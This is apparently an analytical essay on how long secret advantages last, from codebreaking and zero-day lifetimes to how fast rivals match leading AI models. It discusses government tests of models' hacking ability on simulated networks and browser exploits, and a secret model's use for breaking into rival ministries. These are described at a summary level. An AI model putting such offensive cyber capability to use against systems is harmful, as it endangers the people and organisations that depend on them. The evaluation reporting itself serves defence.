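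An ordinary cipher requires both sides to have the same key, so somebody has to deliver it. Walker made money by copying keys after they were delivered. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without sharing a key beforehand, but he had no practical way to do it. His colleague Clifford Cocks found one in late 1973. Early the next year Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to agree on a key over an open line.

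Cocks's method gives the recipient a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages, and a private key, which decrypts them. In a small example, the recipient picks the prime numbers 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The recipient raises 31 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. The private exponent 7 works because 3 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 20. Anyone who can factor 33 can find the 7, so real systems use primes hundreds of digits long.

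Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published the general idea in 1976, along with a method of agreeing keys much like Williamson's. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised a system like Cocks's in 1977 and published it in a journal in 1978. GCHQ had Ellis's idea to itself for about six years, Cocks's for three and a half and Williamson's for less than three. There is no sign that the Americans had help from inside GCHQ. They had their own reason to look, because computer networks were beginning to connect strangers who could not send each other keys by courier.

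Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers, stayed secret for much longer. An analyst encrypts many pairs of messages, with the same chosen difference between the two messages in each pair. The cipher scrambles each message in repeated rounds. If the scrambling is imperfect, certain differences between the two results appear more often than they would by chance. The analyst then tries every value for part of the last round's key, uses each one to undo that round, and keeps the value that produces the expected difference most often.

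A team at IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, when it was designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted for unclassified data. The team strengthened the cipher against the attack but did not explain its design choices. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, wrote in 1994 that IBM had kept quiet after discussions with NSA because an explanation would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in 1990, some 16 years after IBM knew of it.

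How long each secret lasted probably depended on how many outsiders were working on the same problem. By the mid-1970s several academics wanted a way to distribute keys, but very few people outside governments studied how to break modern ciphers. Those who did worked on DES, which IBM had designed to resist differential cryptanalysis. By the late 1980s more outsiders were studying codebreaking, and they had weaker ciphers to practise on.

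A publication date is only the latest possible date at which someone else made the discovery. If Soviet mathematicians found either method in 1972 or 1980, they would have had as much reason as GCHQ or NSA to keep it secret.

### How long software flaws stay secret

Two discoveries are too few to estimate a rate, but software flaws offer hundreds of examples. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied zero-days, which are flaws unknown to a program's maker. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, their data came from a private research group whose members traded in such flaws. The data covered 207 exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a computer) that the group developed between 2002 and 2016.

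The flaws lasted 6.9 years on average before they became public. About a quarter survived less than 18 months and another quarter lasted ten years or more, according to The Intercept (2017). Ablon and Bogart found no pattern to which flaws lasted longer. Severe flaws and flaws in widely available programs did not disappear sooner than others.

Ablon (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, defines the collision rate as the percentage of flaws that others independently discover and disclose in a given period. CyberScoop reports rates of 0.87 percent after 90 days, 5.7 percent after a year and 40 percent over the full 14 years. These figures exclude anyone who found one of the flaws and kept it secret, so the true rate of rediscovery must be higher. The security firm Flashpoint objects that nobody can check the results because the data are closed, and thinks the collision rate looks much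 too low.

Reports disagree on how many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended. Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017) puts the share at 40 percent, while Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* gives it as over half. Either way, the average life of 6.9 years must partly rest on an estimate of how much longer those flaws would stay secret.

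Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found a much higher rate using public data. They counted the flaws that at least two separate parties had reported in the records of four software projects. For three of the projects, they used only flaws of high or critical severity. For the fourth, the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, they also included flaws of medium severity.

| Software | Period | Flaws | Reported more than once | Rate |
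|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

The two studies measured different things. RAND studied flaws held by people who meant to keep them and who probably preferred flaws that others would not easily find. Herr and his co-authors counted flaws that someone had already reported to the maker, many of which must have been easy to find. People also tend to search new code at the same time with the same tools, such as fuzzers, which feed a program junk data until it crashes. Google runs its own fuzzers on Chrome, and Herr's team counted a flaw as rediscovered if both those fuzzers and an outsider found it.

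The 12.7 percent figure is not a yearly rate either. People don't have much reason to report a flaw again once the maker has repaired and announced it, so the researchers could detect a second discovery only between the first report and the repair. In Chrome, 6.9 percent of the flaws had a second report within a month, about eight times RAND's figure for 90 days. Poor record-keeping lowers the recorded rate further. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's list credits only one of them.

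Neither sample is a good match for the flaws an intelligence agency holds. Herr and colleagues cite one small piece of direct evidence. Of five serious flaws in the NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers released, one had already been used by someone else and repaired by the software's maker. That is 20 percent, but of only five flaws, and nobody outside NSA knows how typical they were. In the first version of their paper, Herr and colleagues suggested that rediscovery of the US government's secret flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year, but they dropped this thought experiment when they revised the paper that October.

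All these figures come from a time when people did most of the searching, helped by fuzzers. By 2026, both software makers and attackers could use AI systems to search code for flaws, which probably shortens the life of a zero-day. Some flaws survived for ten years because nobody had the patience to reread old code, which AI systems can do with little human effort. Two groups that use the same model, or similar ones, are also likely to find the same flaws, just as two groups with the same fuzzer do. But an agency with a good model can replace a lost flaw sooner, so each loss matters less. Neither study's data go beyond 2017, so they cannot be used to measure these effects.

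### Adding up the ways to lose a secret

A hazard is the chance per unit of time that an advantage which has survived so far is lost. If the hazard h is constant, the chance that the advantage survives for t years is

S = exp(−ht)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Setting S to one half gives a half-life of 0.693 ÷ h. The average life is 1 ÷ h.

An advantage survives only if it escapes every kind of loss. If the causes are independent, its overall chance of survival is the product of the separate chances, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents:

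exp(−h₁t) × exp(−h₂t) = exp(−(h₁ + h₂)t)

So the hazards can be added together. As an illustration, suppose a codebreaking agency faces a hazard of 0.10 a year from precautionary cipher changes, and 0.05 each from spies, public leaks and independent discovery. The total is 0.25 a year, which gives the secret a half-life of 2.8 years. The table shows what the agency would gain by reducing some of these hazards.

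| What changes | Total hazard per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 2.8 years |
| Half as many leaks | 0.225 | 3.1 years |
| No leaks | 0.20 | 3.5 years |
| No leaks and no spies | 0.15 | 4.6 years |
| No leaks, spies or rediscovery | 0.10 | 6.9 years |

Halving the risk of a leak might take years of security work, but it extends access by less than four months. Even an agency that keeps its secret perfectly will probably lose access within seven years, because the target continues to modernise its ciphers.

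The model fits RAND's zero-days quite well. An average life of 6.9 years implies a hazard of 1 ÷ 6.9, or about 0.145 a year. At a constant hazard, a quarter of the flaws would be lost within 2.0 years, and a quarter would last longer than 9.6 years. The actual figures were under 18 months and about ten years. But others rediscovered and disclosed only 5.7 percent of the flaws a year, which is less than half the hazard of 0.145. Some of the remaining losses may be flaws that disappeared when the maker rewrote the program for other reasons, much as the German navy shut out Hut 8 in 1942 without knowing that anyone was reading its messages.

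If rediscovery accounts for about 0.06 of the 0.145, the half-life of 4.8 years would fall to 2.6 if AI tools tripled the rate of rediscovery and changed nothing else:

0.693 ÷ (0.145 + 0.12) = 2.6 years

Real hazards change over time and depend on one another. The new U-boat machine of 1942 had been planned since at least the spring of 1941, so the chance of a change was low for months and then close to certain. A spy's report can also cause a cipher change. To avoid counting such a loss twice, a model has to count it under spies, as with Black Friday, and include under cipher changes only those that would have happened anyway.

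A mixture of safe and unsafe secrets can also be misleading. Suppose half of an agency's sources have a hazard of 0.5 a year and the other half 0.05. The average hazard starts at 0.275. After five years, only 8 percent of the fragile sources are left, against 78 percent of the durable ones, and the survivors' average hazard is 0.09. The average has dropped because most of the fragile sources have been lost, even though no individual source has become safer.

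RAND's collision rates may reflect a mixture of easy and hard flaws, with the easy ones found first. At a steady 5.7 percent a year, others would have found 56 percent of the flaws in 14 years, but they found only 40 percent. But many of the flaws were also only a few years old when the study ended, so others had less time to find them.

### Grimes's model of how many people can keep a secret

The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to calculate the hazard from the number of people who know. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to test claims such as that NASA had faked the moon landings. He assumed that each of N people has the same small chance, p, of exposing the secret in a given year, whether on purpose or by accident, and that one leak is enough. The hazard is then the chance that at least one of them does so:

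φ = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

and the chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − exp(−φt)

To estimate p, Grimes used three exposed secrets and assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. For PRISM, he used NSA's whole staff of 30,000 and a life of six years. An even chance of exposure over six years requires a φ of 0.693 ÷ 6, or 0.116. With 30,000 people, this gives a p of 4.09 × 10⁻⁶, or about four in a million per person per year.

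His second case was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated. It gave almost the same p as the first, based on 6,700 people and 25 years. The third, a scandal over misleading forensic evidence at the FBI, involved up to 500 people for six years and gave a p about 60 times higher. Grimes used the lowest of the three values so that his estimates would favor the conspirators. With that value, a secret kept by a constant 1,257 people has a 5 percent chance of exposure within ten years. A faked moon landing that involved NASA's peak workforce of 411,000 would have had a 95 percent chance of exposure within 3.7 years.

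Grimes's formula gives odd results for very large groups. Because φ is a probability, it cannot exceed 1, so even a secret shared by everyone on Earth would take three years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure. If the hazard grew in proportion to the number of people, the moon-landing figure would be about 1.8 years. For groups of a few thousand, the difference is negligible.

Grimes also mistakenly multiplied the current hazard by all the time that had passed, instead of adding up the hazard year by year, which is necessary when the number of people changes over time. As conspirators died, his curves therefore showed a falling chance that the secret had already come out. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, written within days of the paper's release, objected that an exposed conspiracy can't become secret again. In PLOS ONE's *Reader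 Comments* (2016), Richard Tol added that the statistician Cox had published models with hazards that vary over time in 1972.

Five weeks after the paper appeared, Grimes (2016) published *Correction*, which replaced the product φt with the integral of φ over time. His main results stood because they had assumed a constant number of people. He had also written that, for a single event whose participants then grow old and die, the chance of exposure would pass 5 percent with about 650 people. He corrected this to about 1,328 people over ten years. Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, uses the corrected form.

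The choice of N is a more serious problem. Robbins thinks only hundreds of people at NSA, or even tens, may have been involved in PRISM. If 300 knew, p would be 100 times Grimes's estimate, because the case gives only the hazard for the whole group, about 0.12 a year. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, makes a similar objection to the moon-landing figure and suggests that a few hundred people might have been in a position to reveal a hoax. With 300 people, the half-life would be about 565 years using Grimes's p and about six years using the higher p, and the model provides no way to choose between them.

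p can vary widely between codebreaking secrets. About 13,000 people worked at two Allied codebreaking centres, and the British government did not confirm the secret of Ultra until 1974, 29 years after the war. With Grimes's p, a group that size would have had about a 22 percent chance of keeping the secret that long. At the FBI's rate, it would almost certainly have failed within four years. The Walker ring was much leakier. By 1984 at least six people on the American side knew about it. Grimes's p would give them a combined risk of about one in 40,000 a year, yet Walker's former wife went to the FBI that November, for personal reasons that did not depend on the size of the group.

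Grimes also assumes that every leak ends a secret. Hagen replies that confessions and rumours often change nothing, because people cannot tell whether to believe them. In August 1943 the German navy had an accurate report that the Allies were reading its orders to U-boats, but it kept using Enigma. Crypto AG kept most of its business after newspapers accused it. A codebreaking agency can also fail to notice its own leak, as happened with Weisband, so it may not know that its secret is already out.

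Hagen also cites the philosopher David Coady's point that a secret may need to last only until it has served its purpose. The Americans needed to hide their reading of Japanese naval messages for only a few weeks before Midway, and the Chicago Tribune's article came too late to help Japan in that battle.

### Whether secrets now last less long

In a 2015 essay for Just Security, Peter Swire argued that the half-life of secrets was falling. Secrets that might once have lasted 25 years or more now often came out much sooner, and governments should plan for disclosure within months or a few years. He gave three kinds of reason. First, computers made it easier to copy, publish and piece together information, and amateur astronomers working together could track spy satellites. Second, agencies depended on contractors and engineers who felt less loyalty to them, and some contractors listed the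 names of classified programmes on their LinkedIn pages. Third, agencies were breaking into systems that could detect intruders, and they relied on many small companies instead of a few telephone monopolies. Instagram, for example, had 13 employees and 30 million users when Facebook bought it in 2012.

These reasons are plausible, but Swire offers examples and does not measure how quickly secrets are lost. The 25 years come from an American rule on when agencies must normally declassify documents, so the figure reflects how long officials want a secret to last, which may be much longer than it does. His leading example is the theft of personnel records for 22 million federal employees and their families. That was a huge loss, but it is weak evidence of how long a method of collecting intelligence stays hidden.

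Older secrets did not always last long either. Hut 8 had been reading the Atlantic U-boats' messages promptly for only about eight months when the U-boats changed their cipher in 1942, and the Americans had been reading Soviet ciphers for about three years before Black Friday. RAND's *Defining a New Paradigm for Government Secrecy* (2015) describes an earlier system in which officials typed up secrets, numbered the most sensitive copies and locked them in safes, which made it fairly easy to track who had access. This description does not fit well with Arlington Hall in the 1940s, where Weisband could probably take papers home overnight, or with the navy's audits, which could not have detected Walker's copying.

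Recent secrets can also seem short-lived simply because the longer-lasting ones have not come out yet. Suppose secrets have always lasted 20 years on average, and a researcher in 2015 studies those that have been exposed. The exposed secrets that began in 1975 will have lasted up to 40 years, with an average of 13.7. Those that began in 2005 will have lasted at most ten years, with an average of 4.6. The researcher would see the average fall by two-thirds even though the true average had stayed at 20 years.

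Swire's argument about the size of leaks is better supported. Walker had to photograph papers a few at a time, whereas Snowden could copy computer files in bulk, so one disloyal employee can now expose many secrets at once. That would shorten the average life of secrets even if employees were no more likely to leak than in Walker's time, but nobody outside the agencies has the data to say by how much.

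### The historical cases compared

This comparison covers the main cases with a known start, though some starting dates are approximate. The lengths measure how long the access or the secret lasted, not how useful it was.

| Case | Start | End | Length | Cause | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British reading of Soviet diplomatic telegrams | By 1923 | 1927–28 | At least 4 years | Publication | Almost none |
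| Hut 8's prompt reading of Atlantic U-boats | June 1941 | February 1942 | 8 months | Precautionary change | 10½ months |
| The same, after the first blackout | December 1942 | March 1943 | 3 months | New weather codebook | 9 days |
| German reading of Naval Cypher No. 3 | By early 1942 | June 1943 | About 1½ years | Britain detected it | Very little |
| American and British reading of Soviet military ciphers | About 1945 | 1948 | About 3 years | Spy | Began after about 6 years |
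| Berlin tunnel | May 1955 | April 1956 | 11 months | Spy | None |
| Soviet reading of US Navy messages with Walker's keys | 1967 | 1983–85 | About 17 years | Retirement and a family member | None known |
| CIA ownership of Crypto AG | 1970 | 2018 | 48 years | Sale | Not attempted |
| Secrecy of PRISM | 2007 | 2013 | 6 years | Publication | Collection continued |
| GCHQ's lead in public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years | Independent discovery | Not possible |
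| IBM and NSA's lead in differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years | Independent discovery | Not possible |

The eleven cases lasted a median of about four years but an average of more than nine, mainly because of Crypto AG. The three longest involved a rigged machine, a theft of keys and a piece of mathematics that few outsiders were looking for. A routine cipher change would not have ended any of these three, and the cases it could have ended all lasted about four years at most. Eleven cases suggest a pattern but are too few for a reliable estimate.

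The lengths also depend on how one divides up the history. Hut 8 lost and regained the ability to read the U-boats' messages, which counts as two short cases here. If Ultra is counted as a single advantage, the British kept it until Germany surrendered.

The table's most important bias is that it includes only cases that have ended and become public. It omits any cipher that an agency has been secretly reading since 1990, for example, and any success that has ended but is recorded only in archives that are still closed. It probably also omits very brief successes, since a codebreaker who reads a system for two weeks leaves little for historians to write about.

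A rough calculation shows how much the missing secrets could matter. The standard way to estimate a constant hazard is to divide the number of losses by the total years of secrecy, including the years of secrets that nobody has lost yet. The table has 11 endings in about 103 years, which gives a hazard of 0.107 and a half-life of 6.5 years. Suppose that agencies hold 11 more secrets, each of which has so far lasted 20 years:

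11 ÷ (103 + 220) = 0.034 a year

The half-life would then be about 20 years, three times as long, on exactly the same historical record.

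## How quickly AI leads have been matched

An AI company loses its lead when somebody else can do the same thing, as GCHQ did in public-key cryptography. Outsiders can date this far more easily for AI, because companies sell access to their best systems and independent testers score them. Engineers call a trained AI system a model and the numbers that make it up its weights. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, keep the weights of their best models private and run them on their own servers. Several Chinese companies publish theirs. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, so any level of ability they reach is available to everybody.

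### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single index of ability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the leading models by an average of four months since 1 January. For each day, it measured how far back it had to go to find a leading model that scored no higher than the best open-weight model then available.

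That figure depends on what counts as catching up. Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results. It used a lenient rule, counting an open-weight model as level with an older leader if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 percent of the samples. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have a higher score on the index itself, the average lag rose to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release by the stricter rule.

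Epoch AI had earlier found that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It gives an average lag of seven months for Chinese models, open or closed, since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. One reason for the difference may be that American companies such as Meta also released open-weight models in those years.

The leaders overtake one another much faster. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top of the index for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen more models had led by June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each, and none led for 100 days. But a model can lose first place to another from the same company. GPT-5's lead ended after 61 days when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scored less than half a point higher, well within the margin of error. Newer OpenAI models also overtook o1-mini and o3-pro. The seven-week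 median therefore underestimates how long a company stays ahead of its rivals.

### Catching up in cyber attacks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures how long leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier in hacking ability, because defenders can use that time to find and repair flaws. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

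The institute gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, matched one released five months before it. The institute also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines where an attacker has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a Claude model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking at release, so on this test it was more than seven months behind the best closed models.

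Closed models progressed faster on the same network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. Within weeks, Anthropic was no longer the only company known to have this ability.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, completed the attack about three months after Mythos Preview, but only once in ten attempts. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that it completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. The two institutes also asked the models to write attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages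 in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest models took full control of the program in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

One success in ten attempts is weak evidence on its own, because the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The average number of steps and the browser attacks are better evidence, and Kimi K3 is well behind on both.

In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Kimi K3 appeared only ten weeks later and rivalled the best American models on key tests, which Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cited as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink. The institutes' assessment, published five days after the Axios article, fits Amodei's estimate better, as does a newer measurement from October summarised in Epoch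 AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Source | Who is behind | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | Open-weight models | January 2023–October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability | Open-weight models | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| Epoch AI, general ability | Chinese models | Since 2023 | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| UK AISI, cyber | Open-weight models | Released January–September 2025 | 6–10 months |
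| UK AISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The lag may have grown since. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that it could reach nine months if American companies stop Chinese companies from learning from their models. Little evidence supports this forecast. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* still put the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind.

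### What the measurements miss

Most of these figures measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. A company with a lead needs to know how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the forward-looking gap and notes that it is harder to estimate because it depends on the follower's future computing power, staff and help from AI. Between January and May 2026, the average gap on Epoch's index was 8 points. A follower gaining 2 points a month would make that up in four months, and one gaining 1 point a month would take eight. OpenAI took eight and a half months to improve by about the same amount, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5.

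Percentages can make the gap look smaller still. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. If the leader scores 97 out of 100 on a test and the follower 94, the gap is about 3 percent, but the follower makes twice as many mistakes. Tom's Hardware reports November scores of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, a gap of 28 percent. The firm had recently added tests on which Chinese models did slightly worse, so the two percentages are not comparable.

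Tests can also make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Models that do well on tests may also not be useful for real work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for anything of economic value, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that customers pay Anthropic for. The security firm Irregular tested Kimi K3 on long simulated attacks that no publicly evaluated model could complete at the end of 2025. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 could complete some of them, as closed models had done a few months earlier, and that it still lacked mainly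 reliability.

A smaller error in the other direction is that UK AISI probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not spend time getting the best performance out of them.

### Models the public cannot use

Testers can only compare models they have access to. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, and a competitor matches it six months after it goes on sale, testers will measure a lag of six months when the real lag is nine.

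Anthropic at first restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a sharp rise in software flaws disclosed after the model appeared. Anthropic's best public model in mid-April, Claude Opus 4.7, scores about 156 on Epoch's index. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, which scores 161. If Fable 5 was roughly as capable as Mythos Preview, which is only a guess, the partners were about two months ahead of Anthropic's ordinary customers. Anyone who could pay for GPT-5.5 had a model with comparable hacking ability much sooner.

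In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in October by a model it had not released. Many included proofs that a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that results without computer-checked proofs could contain errors. It had already used the model for a claim it made in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. OpenAI therefore had the model at least a month before the manuscripts came out, and presumably longer, since it also had to train it.

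In both cases the company chose to disclose the model. Outsiders cannot tell how far ahead an undisclosed model would be. Commercial pressure probably keeps companies from holding a model back for long, because a model earns nothing from customers until they can use it, and a rival may overtake it in the meantime.

### How followers catch up

OpenAI cannot have built GPT-5.5 by copying Anthropic's Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 went on sale on 23 April, the same month that Mythos Preview set the record, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) allows about three months for a training run alone. The two companies had been working on similar problems in parallel, much as GCHQ and the academics at Stanford had. Having several such rivals shortens a lead, because their hazards (rates of matching the leader) add up. If each of four companies would need eight months on average to match a new model,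 at a constant hazard of 1/8 a month, their combined hazard would be 4/8 a month, and the first would match it after two months on average.

Poorer companies find it harder to keep up through their own research. Epoch calculates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, so richer ones can test more ideas. DeepSeek invented more efficient methods because it was short of chips, but OpenAI and Google made most of the biggest advances, including reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

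A follower can save much of the cost of research by reconstructing the leader's work. Epoch's example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small team of academics came close to reproducing within seven months of its release, even though little information was public. Ideas also spread through staff who change jobs and, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, through blog posts and San Francisco house parties. Researchers have left OpenAI for the smaller French company Mistral, but the richest companies can usually outbid the others for staff. Epoch estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

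Knowing that a rival has succeeded also helps a company catch up, because it can put its best people on the problem without fearing that it has no solution. OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. Open-weight developers had needed more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a set of programming tasks. R1 did not fully catch up with OpenAI's model, but Epoch thinks DeepSeek may have trained it with about a tenth of the computing power.

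Such a gain in efficiency matters because the Chinese companies have so little computing power. The United States has roughly 16 times as much as China, according to 80,000 Hours. If each year's best models needed four times as much computing power as the last year's, a country with a sixteenth of the computing power would be two years behind (4 × 4 = 16), all else being equal. The comparison is crude, since national totals also include chips used to answer customers' questions. Even so, a lag of only about half a year suggests that Chinese developers are making up much of the shortage in other ways.

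### Distillation and the accusations of 2026

One way to match a lead is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. The follower sends the stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It doesn't need the stronger model's weights.

Epoch describes a test of how much ability distillation transfers. Researchers distilled R1, which uses 37 billion of its weights at a time, into smaller models. R1 solved 79.8 percent of competition mathematics problems, while a copy with 32 billion weights solved 72.6 percent and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9 percent. On difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, the larger copy 62.1 percent and the smaller one 33.8 percent. Distillation therefore works best when the follower can already run a fairly large model.

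Across a broad range of abilities, Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation could cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold, though probably not tenfold. The reduction can be much larger for a narrow skill such as school mathematics. Distillation cannot replace all of a follower's own training, because reasoning models also learn by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check.

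By the spring of 2026, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of distilling an Anthropic model, according to The Decoder. In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation, and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among those responsible. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* adds that OpenAI has similarly accused people associated with Moonshot.

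Moonshot had rejected the charge in July, telling a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3 improved because of original changes to the model's design. Several other leading Chinese developers have also denied relying on distillation. Outsiders cannot settle the question, because Anthropic's count comes from its own records and the Chinese companies do not publish their training data. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can improve its design and still train on a rival's answers.

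The amount of data Anthropic alleges would certainly be enough to matter. Models process text in short pieces called tokens. At 500 tokens per exchange, 200 million exchanges would contain 100 billion tokens, and Epoch notes that about 4 billion are enough to distill R1. But Anthropic attributes the exchanges to several companies, which may have used many of them for something else.

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's weak cyber results support the accusations of distillation. A model trained on a stronger model's answers might do well on ordinary questions and poorly at hacking if the stronger model refused to help with attacks. But a developer that had few chips and concentrated on coding could get the same results without distillation.

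Later delays are somewhat better evidence. Z.ai planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told reporters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. On 19 November, a new American rule also began restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses that access completely. These accounts come from unnamed people, and a company that misses a release date has reasons to blame the American government. But the chip rule took effect too late to explain all of Z.ai's delay.

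ChinaTalk tries to estimate how much Chinese developers gain in total from following closely, including from distillation, proven methods and ready-made training problems. It concludes that they are six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow. If those figures are right, distillation alone accounts for at most about seven months of the difference.

### What a secret model would deny its rivals

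Keeping a model secret would close some of these routes and leave others open:

| Route | If rivals can use the model | If nobody outside knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Open, unless the developer detects it | Closed |
| Published research | Open where the developer explains its methods | Only older work available |
| Knowing that it is possible | Open from the day of the announcement | Closed until someone sees a result or hears a rumour |
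| Staff who change jobs | Open | Still open |
| Parallel research | Open | Still open |
| More computing power | Open | Still open |

Some cases fall between the two columns. Hiding a model's written reasoning, which American companies increasingly do, leaves anyone distilling the model with only its final answers. Restricting access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, makes distillation much harder, but rivals still learn what to aim for, as they did from OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts.

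ChinaTalk uses this to argue that delaying the release of American models would have smaller drawbacks than people expect. Suppose following closely saves Chinese developers about six months. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose six months of new models to learn from. The best public models on each side might then look closer together, while the American companies' internal lead stayed the same or grew. On ChinaTalk's figures, a completely secret model might keep its lead over Chinese developers for about twice as long as a public one, assuming that Chinese developers' own research did not speed up to compensate and that nobody stole the weights.

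Secrecy would help much less against a rival with plenty of chips and researchers, since OpenAI matched Mythos Preview on the simulated network too soon to have copied it. A company that wanted to hide even the existence of an ability would also have to use it carefully, because a sudden run of mathematical proofs or newly discovered software flaws would make rivals look for an explanation. The German navy looked for one when Allied aircraft kept appearing at its refuelling points.

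## What would decide the life of a secret AI advantage

A government with a secret AI model could gain two advantages from it. The first is knowledge of specific flaws. If the model finds 500 zero-days in software that a rival's ministries use, the government can break into those ministries until somebody repairs the flaws. Like codebreaking, this advantage depends on the target's ignorance. The second is the ability to find new flaws, because the model can search the software again after every repair. The government keeps this advantage until rivals have a model just as good.

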